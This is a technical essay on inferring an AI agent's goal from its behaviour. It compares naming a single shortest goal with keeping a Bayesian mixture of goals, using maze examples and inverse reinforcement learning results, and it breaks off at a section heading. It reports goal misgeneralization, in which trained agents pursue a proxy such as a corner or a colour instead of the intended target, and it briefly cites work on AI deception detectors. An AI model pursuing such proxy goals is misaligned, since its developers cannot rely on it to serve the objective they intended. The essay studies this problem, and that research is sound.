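# Inferring a System's Goal from Its Behaviour: One Shortest Goal or a Weighted Mixture of Goals

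## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Goal inference means working out, from a record of what a system did, which outcomes it was acting to bring about. People do this informally when they guess what a stranger on a station platform is looking for. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to score highly on a given reward function, which is a rule that scores what happens. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the system's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first machine-learning treatment of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that the same behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

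An observer with many candidate goals can choose one, usually the one with the shortest description, or keep them all and assign each a probability. The choice hardly matters while the system stays in familiar situations, where the candidates that fit the evidence predict the same behaviour, but their predictions may differ in new ones. This is a practical concern for AI because developers train a system in one range of situations and then release it into a wider one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system trained on an objective may instead pursue a proxy that happened to correlate with it during training.

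### Goals, policies and planners

From here on, a goal means a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. The observer models the system as trying to make this score high. Much of the literature uses the term "reward function" instead, but the difference won't matter here. The definition implies nothing about how the system works internally. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

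A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks actions given what it observes. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, write it as a function that takes the whole history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. Behaviour is direct evidence about the policy but only indirect evidence about the goal, since a system can pursue the same goal well or badly. To infer the goal from the policy, the observer has to assume a planner, which is a way of turning a goal into a policy, including how often the system errs.

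Orseau and colleagues use a simple planner. At each step the agent takes one of the best available actions with probability $1-\epsilon$, and with probability $\epsilon$ it takes one of the others, all equally likely. In Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the planner instead chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it picks the better action more reliably. Under this planner, a mistake that loses a lot of expected reward is less likely than one that loses a little, whereas the $\epsilon$ planner makes a slight detour exactly as likely as a step in the opposite direction.

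Once the planner is fixed, each goal assigns a probability to the observed behaviour, which measures how well the goal fits. Suppose a system on a grid can move in four directions, exactly one move is best at each step, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Ten observed steps have a probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.1/3$, or about 0.013, under a goal for which nine of them were best moves, and about 5 in 100 trillion under a goal for which only one was. If the moves were chosen uniformly at random, the probability would be about one in a million.

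All this assumes that the observer knows what the agent believes, because the best move depends on where the agent believes the target is. That assumption is harmless on a small grid, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that inferring goals is much harder with language models. According to the paper, observers of an animal can make reasonable guesses about its drives, such as food, flight and mating, but observers of a language model are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many different combinations of goals and beliefs can yield the same predictions.

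### Why every behaviour fits some goal

Every deterministic policy perfectly maximises some utility function. For any given policy, one such function assigns 1 whenever the system takes the action that the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less. The essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses this construction to show that a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A are both perfect utility maximisers. Saying that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

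Constant reward functions are also degenerate candidates. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that they are among the infinitely many reward functions that make a given policy optimal, since no action is a mistake if every outcome scores the same. A constant goal is easy to rule out because it predicts the behaviour no better than chance, so a goal that fits will beat it. The action-copying goal is harder to rule out because no goal can fit better under the same planner. In the ten-step example, under that goal the one wrong turn is intended, so the record has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, well above the 0.013 it has under the goal a sensible observer would name.

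An observer who has seen only the record has to write the copying goal as a list of actions, at two bits for each choice among four directions, so its description grows with every step. The copying goal also implies nothing about step eleven except what the observer chooses to add. "Reach the top-right corner" stays the same length however long the record is, and it does have a consequence for step eleven. The usual remedy is therefore to penalize each goal by the length of its description.

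Penalising length helps identify the goal only if the planner is held fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who must infer planner and goal together. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and output that policy regardless. These degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible. Any pair that produces the policy also describes it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description, and the degenerate pairs are only a few instructions longer than that. Length also can't separate a pair from the one in which both planner and reward are reversed. An agent that competently seeks cheese behaves just like one that wants to avoid cheese and reliably picks its worst option, and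 their descriptions differ by only a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumption about rationality that does not come from the observations. They were considering human preferences, where the planner has many entangled biases. The assumption that an agent mostly does what serves its goal is far easier to justify for an artificial agent in a maze, but it is still an assumption. A length penalty also doesn't help with the twitching robot, because its copying goal ("twitch") is very short. Handling that case requires comparing goals with descriptions that mention no goal.

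### Description length and Bayes' rule

The description length of a goal, $L(g)$, is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a simple example in which the candidates are on a numbered list and specifying number $k$ takes $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits. The eighth candidate then takes 7 bits and the 1,024th takes 21. Richer languages build goals out of concepts, and a goal is short if the language has convenient words for it.

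Fit can go into the same currency. If a goal gives the observed behaviour $B$ the probability $P(B \mid g)$, then it takes $-\log_2 P(B \mid g)$ bits to encode the behaviour for someone who already has the goal; the 0.013 above comes to 6.3 bits. The sum of the two is the length of what information theorists call a two-part code:

$$L(g) - \log_2 P(B \mid g)$$

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the first term as a complexity penalty, meaning that a candidate that takes extra bits to describe loses unless it saves at least as many bits in encoding the data.

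How much this matters depends on how long the record is. Suppose a goal takes 20 bits to describe and the system makes the best move for it nine times out of ten. After ten steps, that goal's total is 26.3 bits. The copying goal has a lower total of 21.5 bits, with 20 for the list of moves and 1.5 for the fit. After a hundred steps at the same error rate, the total is about 83 bits for the first goal and 215 for the copying goal.

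A length also translates into a probability. The convention is to give each goal a prior weight, its weight before any evidence, of $2^{-L(g)}$, so that every additional bit halves it. (If no description is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, which is what lets them serve as probabilities.) The translation runs the other way too, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) simply writes the length of a hypothesis as minus the base-2 logarithm of its prior weight. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each goal once the behaviour is in:

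$$P(g \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid g)\, 2^{-L(g)}}{\sum_{g'} P(B \mid g')\, 2^{-L(g')}}$$

The numerator is fit times prior weight, and the denominator sums that product over all the candidates so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a handful of candidates, the calculation can be done by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with realistic reward functions there is an exact answer only in a few special cases, so researchers approximate.

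### What an observer can report

An observer with a list of candidate goals, and a length and a fit for each, can report one of three things. The first is the best-fitting goal, which makes the behaviour most probable regardless of the goal's length. The second is the shortest goal, a slightly loose name for the goal with the smallest two-part total, which is its length plus a penalty for poor fit. The third is the whole posterior, which gives a probability for every candidate.

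By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of a goal's posterior probability is its two-part total plus a constant that is the same for every goal. The shortest goal is therefore the most probable one under the $2^{-L}$ prior. An observer who names only that goal and an observer who keeps the whole posterior rank the goals the same way, but the second also retains the less probable ones.

Inferring one goal has been more common than inferring a distribution over goals. Choi and Kim showed that five earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms each choose the most probable reward function under some prior. In four of the five, the prior is uniform, so it doesn't affect the choice and the algorithm returns the goal that fits best by its own measure of fit. A single short goal is appealing because people can state it, check it and act on it. Ramachandran and Amir object that the data rarely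 support only one answer. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state $s_1$, where its usual action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value $s_1$, or it may value $s_2$ or $s_3$ and keep coming back to try again. Because the behaviour fits all of these goals, they call for a distribution over goals.

### A maze with four explanations

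The same problem arises in an example simple enough to calculate with. An observer watches a trained agent in 100 mazes. The walls differ from maze to maze, but a piece of yellow cheese always lies in the top-right corner, and the agent always goes there. The cheese is the only yellow object and the only food. The observer has four candidate goals.

| Label | Goal | Description length |
|---|---|---|
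| T | reach the top-right corner | 20 bits |
| C | reach the cheese | 21 bits |
| Y | reach the yellow object | 21 bits |
| F | reach food | 22 bits |

The planner is the same for all four goals, and in each maze it gives the agent a 0.98 probability of ending up at the place its goal picks out. The four goals pick out the same place in each of the 100 mazes, so each gives the record the same probability, 0.98^100, and they tie for best fit. An observer who wants the shortest goal reports T, which is shortest by one bit. The posterior keeps all four, with more weight on the shorter ones.

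The lengths are stipulated, not measured. Armstrong and Mindermann recall that switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. A different language could therefore easily reverse the one-bit difference between T and C.

Watching more mazes of the same kind would not help either, because each new one multiplies all four probabilities by the same 0.98. The observer would have to change the mazes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for experiments to identify an agent's goal in principle: the observer sees everything, the agent is an optimal maximiser that generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design environments and test the agent in them. An observer who has only a record of the 100 mazes can't meet the last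 condition.

A situation is off-distribution if it differs in kind from those in which the system has been observed. A 101st maze with unfamiliar walls and the cheese in its usual corner is new, but it is the same kind of maze as the others. A maze is off-distribution if the cheese is at the bottom left, or if it contains a yellow key or a loaf of bread. In such mazes, "the corner", "the cheese", "the yellow object" and "food" may no longer all refer to the same place.

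The example is a tidied version of a real experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this training setup to Hubinger in 2019. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The agent thus tended to follow colour rather than shape, though nothing in the training had favoured either.

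A real agent may not fit any of the four candidates neatly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network heads for the top-right corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others. We would not expect this mix from an agent that followed either T or C 98% of the time.

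## Attributing the single shortest goal

An observer who has to name one goal for the maze agent would name T, "reach the top-right corner", because it has the shortest two-part total. Encoding the 100 observed outcomes takes 2.9 bits under any of the four goals. Adding the length of each goal gives totals of 22.9 bits for T, 23.9 each for C (the cheese) and Y (the yellow object), and 24.9 for F (food). Whether T's one-bit lead justifies dropping the other three depends on how much evidence a bit amounts to, and on whether the lengths mean anything.

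### From bits to odds

Write $S(g)$ for the two-part total, $L(g) - \log_2 P(B \mid g)$. The numerator of Bayes' rule is then $2^{-S(g)}$, and the denominator cancels in a comparison of two goals $g$ and $h$:

$$\frac{P(g \mid B)}{P(h \mid B)} = 2^{\,S(h) - S(g)}$$

A lead in bits therefore converts directly into odds. (Strictly, the smallest total belongs to the most probable single description. A goal with several descriptions is entitled to their combined weight.)

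| Lead | Odds | Probability of the leader against one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 |

Comparing a goal with one rival at a time can mislead when there are many rivals. T is twice as probable as C, twice as probable as Y and four times as probable as F, but the three together are 1.25 times as probable as T, so T is probably wrong even though it is the most probable goal. The same problem can arise when the lead over each rival is large. A thousand rivals, each ten bits behind, would together be about as probable as the leader, and a rich language can easily supply that many because each additional bit doubles the number of possible descriptions.

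Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest two-part total is called the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive it from Bayes' rule in the same way. They note that the observer usually doesn't know the right prior, and that MDL in effect replaces it with one that depends on the code. They also study an ideal version that uses the shortest possible descriptions throughout, and find that it agrees with Bayes' rule when the data look random given the chosen hypothesis, with no pattern left over. This condition fails if, for example, an agent on a grid takes a wrong turn one step in ten and every wrong turn goes west. The $\epsilon$ planner treats the three wrong directions as equally likely, so $-\log_2 P(B \mid g)$ includes about 1.6 bits for the direction of each mistake. The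 shortest encoding would instead state "always west" once, so the two totals differ and may rank the goals differently.

### The case for committing

A single goal is easy to read and test. T implies that if somebody moves the cheese to the bottom left, the agent will still end up in the top-right corner 98% of the time. Going to the cheese instead has a probability of at most 0.02 under T and 0.98 under C, so if the agent does that, one maze favours C by at least 5.6 bits. T's one-bit lead then becomes odds of at least 24 to 1 against T.

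Using a single goal also takes less computation. The observer runs the planner once per maze, whereas a mixture needs a run for every candidate, and a code with descriptions of up to 20 bits allows about a million candidates. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* identifies this as the practical difficulty with averaging over hypotheses, since in many cases the average cannot be computed and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation. Finding the shortest goal also requires a search. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that, in a general-purpose programming language, no program can find the shortest description of every possible set of data. Practical versions of MDL use a more restricted language, which makes the search feasible but misses some regularities.

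Committing to the shortest goal barely changes the forecast when its lead is large, but can change it noticeably when the lead is small. Vitányi and Li illustrate the effect of a small lead with a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of 1/3. An observer who commits to the likelier hypothesis forecasts heads with probability 1/3, but the average over both hypotheses is 4/9. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a one-bit lead, the same as T has over C. With a ten-bit lead, the average would differ from 1/3 by about 0.0003.

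Poland and Hutter (2018), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, prove that an observer who always forecasts with the current MDL choice converges on the right predictions, provided the true model is among the candidates. But the bound on the accumulated error is exponentially larger than for the mixture. The mixture's expected squared errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. For a 20-bit model, which has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the mixture's bound is about 14, while the MDL bound is on the order of a million.

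These are worst cases, and an actual observer may make far fewer errors. A bound on the total number of errors also doesn't determine when they will happen. An observer could make no errors in a hundred mazes with the cheese in the corner, then make its first when somebody moves the cheese.

All these odds depend on the assumption that shorter goals are more likely. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for that belief under any definition of simplicity, and asks instead whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions. The paper also quotes Sterkenburg (2025), who defends Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a means to an end in statistical learning, without assuming that the truth is simple. This defence gives a learner a reason to use a length penalty, but it doesn't show that the odds are literally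 2 to 1 that the maze agent is after the corner rather than the cheese.

### Language dependence

Suppose the description language gains a short word for cheese, which shortens C from 21 bits to 18. C is now two bits shorter than T, and the odds of T to C go from 2:1 to 1:4. The agent's behaviour hasn't changed, but the observer now reports the cheese as its goal instead of the corner, and predicts that the agent will go to the cheese in any maze where the cheese isn't in the corner.

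There is a limit to how much a change of language can do. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved what is now called the invariance theorem in the 1960s. Let $K_A(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $A$ that outputs $x$. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $x$,

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for $B$ in $A$. Any program in $B$ then runs in $A$ when combined with the interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on $x$. The same is true with $A$ and $B$ swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

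The descriptions of the maze goals are about 20 bits long, and an interpreter for a real programming language would be many times longer. The theorem therefore allows any ordering of the goals by length. The gap between two goals can change by up to twice the constant, since one length can rise while the other falls. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with the complexity of short sequences, calls this dependence on the choice of machine a fundamental problem and notes that for any given sequence, some machine makes that sequence as simple as possible. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by keeping the old language and adding one very short program that stands for a long one, as the short word for cheese does.

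Most people would call a language unreasonable if it were built to favour one answer, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark by Kolmogorov, who expected description lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even if he was right, a difference of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of $2^{100}$, so a goal that is shorter than its rival by one bit in one language could easily be longer in another.

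More data can outweigh the choice of language only when the goals keep giving different probabilities to what the agent does. The constant stays fixed as the record grows, so the difference in fit between two such goals will eventually exceed it. T and C give the same probabilities as long as the cheese stays in the corner, so their order would still depend on the language after a million such mazes.

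An observer can at least choose the language in a principled way. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes early MDL work that used codes the researchers found intuitively reasonable, and warns that this makes the procedure arbitrary. One alternative, which Rissanen proposed when he introduced the method, is a code that minimizes the total length in the worst case over all possible data. Such codes are cumbersome and not always feasible. Another is to use knowledge of the domain to choose the code.

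For a trained network, the observer would need to know which concepts the network tends to learn, and these need not be the ones with short names. In Langosco and colleagues' yellow line experiment, an observer whose language had equally long words for "yellow" and "line" would have given even odds to the agent following the colour or the shape. The agent mostly followed the colour, apparently because something about the network or its training made colour easier to learn. The observer could not have inferred this from the language.

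### When the planner is unknown too

The maze calculations hold the planner fixed at 98% reliability. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer has to infer the planner too. But their observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the system does in every state, including states in which nobody has observed it. A planner $p$ is a function from reward functions to policies, and a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

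Their argument starts with three compatible pairs that anyone who has $\pi$ can construct, without any idea of what the system is after:

- a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the copying goal as its reward function;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the copying goal.

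These three are the degenerate pairs. Each adds only a few instructions to $\pi$, say $c$ bits in a reasonable language. So if the shortest compatible pair has length $K$, none of the three is longer than $K + c$.

Every compatible pair of planner and reward, including the true one, has a reversed twin that negates both and is at most two negations longer. By the conversion above, a difference of a few bits could favour the shorter pair by 8 to 1 or 16 to 1, but the choice of language can change which pair is shorter. A language built around costs and minimisation, as much of engineering is, would put the extra negations in the other pair.

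The rest of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair a sensible person would choose is longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a human being has to specify, for every situation, how far the person's action falls short of what they want. This takes a great deal of information, and knowing exactly what people do isn't enough to tell which parts of it are mistakes. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An account of those people's preferences has to classify that influence as a bias, fix its size, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

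This conjecture is the weakest step. If the behaviour really does come from a goal and a biased planner, the sensible pair may be the shortest way of generating it, even if that pair is very long. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write down $\pi$ would be to write the sensible pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt this for humans, among them that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one. The conjecture seems more plausible for a small network trained on one simple task, but even there the reversed pair would differ in length from the sensible one by only a few bits.

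Other length penalties don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding running time to the description length. This penalises the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action to compare their rewards. But a planner that recognises this kind of reward function can skip the comparison and read the action off directly, so the pair runs about as fast as the policy alone. Penalising only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a pair can meet that condition by being degenerate in one way in some states and in another way in the rest.

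### Why a mixture inherits the problem

Keeping every compatible pair and weighting it by its probability does not avoid these problems. Each pair gives the known policy a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior. If a reward function and its negative have equal weight, they average to zero for every outcome, and the indifferent planner's zero reward adds nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that under a simplicity prior the posterior would favour degenerate solutions.

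This does no harm to forecasts of the same system with the same planner, because all the compatible pairs produce the same policy, but it can make forecasts wrong when the planner changes. Suppose developers improve the maze agent's planning without changing its goal. If the goal is to reach the cheese, the agent should now reach it faster. If the agent has been trying to avoid the cheese and reliably picking its worst option, a competent planner would take it as far from the cheese as possible. If the agent is rewarded for copying the old policy, its behaviour should stay the same. A mixture with comparable weight on all three goals fairly represents our ignorance, but it is little use for predicting what the agent will do.

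Behaviour alone is also a poor basis for helping a system achieve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues on regret, which is how much reward an agent loses by not acting optimally. For any policy a helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. An observer can't rule out that reward function if the system's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

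### Adding an assumption about the planner

The reply is to restrict the planner. In the maze, assuming that the agent reaches its target 98% of the time is enough to eliminate the reversed goal. An agent that tried to avoid the cheese and succeeded 98% of the time would produce the record of 100 visits with a probability of $0.02^{100}$. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they determine what counts as a mistake. The two argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

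Too strong an assumption about the agent's planner also causes errors. Observers commonly assume that the agent picks better actions more often and errs at random. If the agent instead makes the same mistake repeatedly, an observer who assumes this will interpret the mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work in which a misspecified model of a person's reward function led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

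The right planner isn't always enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider agents that don't discount future reward at a constant rate. People seem to be like this. They may care a lot about whether a reward comes today or tomorrow, but hardly at all about whether it comes on day 30 or day 31. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of such agents generally contains too little information about the reward function to identify the policy that would be optimal for it.

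Assumptions can also come from looking inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confident play that he has the winning hand. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read her algorithm would see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or estimates it from how confidently Bob plays and calls when it is below one half. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the algorithm stand for, and the variables in brains and neural networks are not labelled.

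### Defining goal-directedness by length

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has tried to define goal-directedness from a system's policy alone. Under the simplest definition, a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function $U$ and some beliefs $\zeta$ about the environment. Every policy meets this definition, because it is optimal either for the copying goal or under the belief that any departure from the policy ends in catastrophe.

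The natural repair is to require short descriptions of $U$ and $\zeta$. Since lengths depend on the language up to a constant, though, there is no principled place to draw the line. A sharp definition has to concern something that can grow without limit, so Kosoy considers requiring the policy to be much more complex than the utility function and the beliefs together. But "the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" is itself a description of the policy, which means that

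$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + \text{constant}$$

Kosoy's objection is that if complexity means program length alone, no policy can be much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* makes a similar proposal, measuring purpose as the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. The same objection seems to apply to this measure if it also uses program length alone.

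Her way out is to count computation as well as length. The rules of chess fit on a page, but playing well from those rules takes either an enormous search or a large store of knowledge. Let $C$ be a measure that adds the logarithms of computing costs to program length. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are some $U$ and $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that achieves at least as much expected utility satisfies

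$$C(\pi') \ge C(U) + D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g$$

Here $D$ measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior $\zeta_0$ that favours simple environments. The score is high when the goal has a short description, the beliefs are not contrived, and no policy with a short description does as well. The copying goal scores about zero because its description is about as long as that of the policy it copies. The twitching robot can't score high either, because twitching is itself a policy with a short description.

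Kosoy later found that program length alone can work after all, if $\zeta_0$ is the Solomonoff prior, a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses that is not itself computable. Adopting $\zeta_0$ as the agent's beliefs then adds nothing to the right-hand side, even though no finite program computes the optimal policy for it. The drawback is that only an uncomputable policy can be perfectly goal-directed in this sense.

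Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has a nearly unique goal. If the policy scores high enough under two pairs of utility function and beliefs, acting optimally for one should be almost optimal for the other. That would limit how much near-tied goals could matter for very capable agents. Kosoy offered the conjecture against Armstrong's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. She has since said she thinks her formal statement of it is false, though another version might hold.

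## Keeping a probability for every candidate goal

An observer can also keep T, C, Y and F on the list and use all four in each forecast. Ramachandran and Amir call this Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The observer doesn't have to choose one goal on the basis of a one-bit lead, and the method guarantees a limit on the total error of the forecasts. That guarantee is weaker than it looks when the system is about to meet a new kind of situation.

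### The posterior and the mixture prediction

In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the observer has a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions and a record $B$ of the action $a_i$ that the agent took in each state $s_i$. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, and its policy doesn't change over time. Given the reward function, each action then depends only on the current state, so the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of the actions. With the exponential planner, Bayes' rule gives

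$$P(R \mid B) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a,R)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The symbol $\propto$ means the observer rescales the results to add up to 1.

The prior can be based on something other than description lengths. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, and one concentrated near zero if most states probably carry little reward. If a few states are probably goals and the rest are not, they suggest a prior with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards.

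In the maze, the $2^{-L}$ prior gives T, C, Y and F probabilities in the ratio 4:2:2:1. All four fit the record equally well, so their posterior probabilities have the same ratio.

| Goal | Prior weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| T (corner) | $2^{-20}$ | 0.444 |
| C (cheese) | $2^{-21}$ | 0.222 |
| Y (yellow object) | $2^{-21}$ | 0.222 |
| F (food) | $2^{-22}$ | 0.111 |

To forecast what the system will do next, call it $y$, the observer averages the goals' own forecasts:

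$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_g P(g \mid B)\,P(y \mid g, B)$$

This is the mixture prediction. In another maze of the familiar kind, it gives the agent a 0.98 probability of ending up at the cheese in the corner, the same as T gives on its own.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated environments of 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated one agent that had stopped learning a little short of the optimal policy and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true reward functions, and policies based on them lost less reward. Those policies ran in the same environments where the observer had watched the agents, so the comparison doesn't test forecasts in new environments.

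### When the error rate is unknown

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude an agent that sometimes takes a random action in order to explore. Orseau and colleagues assume just such an agent, with error rate $\epsilon$, but their observer doesn't need to know the rate. The observer averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If there are $A$ possible actions, one of which is best at each step, and the agent took the best action in $T^+$ of $T$ steps, the average works out to

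$$P(B \mid g) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}\left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-T^+}$$

For an agent that made nine best moves out of ten on the grid, this is 1/330, or about 0.003. An observer who knew that $\epsilon$ was 0.1 would get 0.013, so not knowing the rate lowers the result by a factor of about four, or two bits.

Values of $\epsilon$ near 1 describe an agent that almost always avoids its best action, and including them partly brings back the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. With only two actions, a goal whose best action the agent always took and one whose best action it never took both get a probability of $1/(T+1)$. The observer then can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, however long the record. Allowing only error rates below one half would let the observer tell them apart. With four actions the problem is much smaller, because each departure from the best action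 reduces a goal's probability by a further factor of three.

### Goals that almost any behaviour would serve

The denominator in the first formula sums over the actions that the agent could have taken, and its value depends on the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant and treat it as one in their proof that their sampling method converges. Taken literally, their version favours reward functions that make everything valuable. Under a uniform prior, the most probable reward function would give every state the maximum reward, although it would predict the agent's actions no better than chance.

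Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that an agent takes the first of two actions. Under goal A the actions are worth 10 and 9, and under goal B they are worth 2 and 0. Without the denominator, the choice favours A by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000. With the denominator, the choice has a probability of 0.73 under A and 0.88 under B, so it slightly favours B. The probability depends only on how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives.

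Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* that the same mistake occurs in current work. Their candidate goals are states to reach, and they train a network to estimate the posterior over these goals from one demonstration. They prove that an existing imitation method systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy because it leaves out the corresponding term. That term reflects how much reward an agent would collect along all possible paths, so a demonstration is good evidence for a goal only if it collects more reward than that.

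The same reasoning applies even if the observer doesn't know which part of the world is the agent. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) considers cellular automata, which are worlds made of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. The evidence is a structure, which is a pattern of cells at a particular time. Each candidate utility function $u$ stands for the hypothesis that an approximately rational chooser picked this structure to maximise $u$. Bayes' rule then gives each $u$ a posterior probability, starting from a prior that favours utility functions with short descriptions. Under any given $u$, the probabilities of all the structures that could have occupied those cells add up to 1, so if many of them would serve $u$ equally well, each gets only a small share. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which rises in almost any environment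 with or without the structure, so people don't usually conclude that raising entropy is the structure's goal.

### Averaging goals and averaging predictions

An observer can use a posterior over goals to predict what the agent will do or to act on its behalf, and these two uses are easy to confuse. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for someone acting on the agent's behalf is the optimal policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This policy can be a poor prediction of what the agent itself will do.

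Suppose an agent will go through one of three doors, and two goals are equally probable. Under the first goal, the doors are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and under the second, 0, 0.6 and 1. Their average values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so a helper choosing for the agent should pick the middle door. But an agent with either goal would aim for an outer door, so the mixture predicts each outer door with a probability of nearly half and the middle door with only the small probability that the planner assigns to mistakes.

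Oesterheld also averages goals, defining a structure's welfare as the sum of all utility functions, each weighted by its posterior probability. In his view, this average doesn't estimate a hidden, actual utility function, because nothing exists beyond the structure itself.

### Several descriptions of one goal

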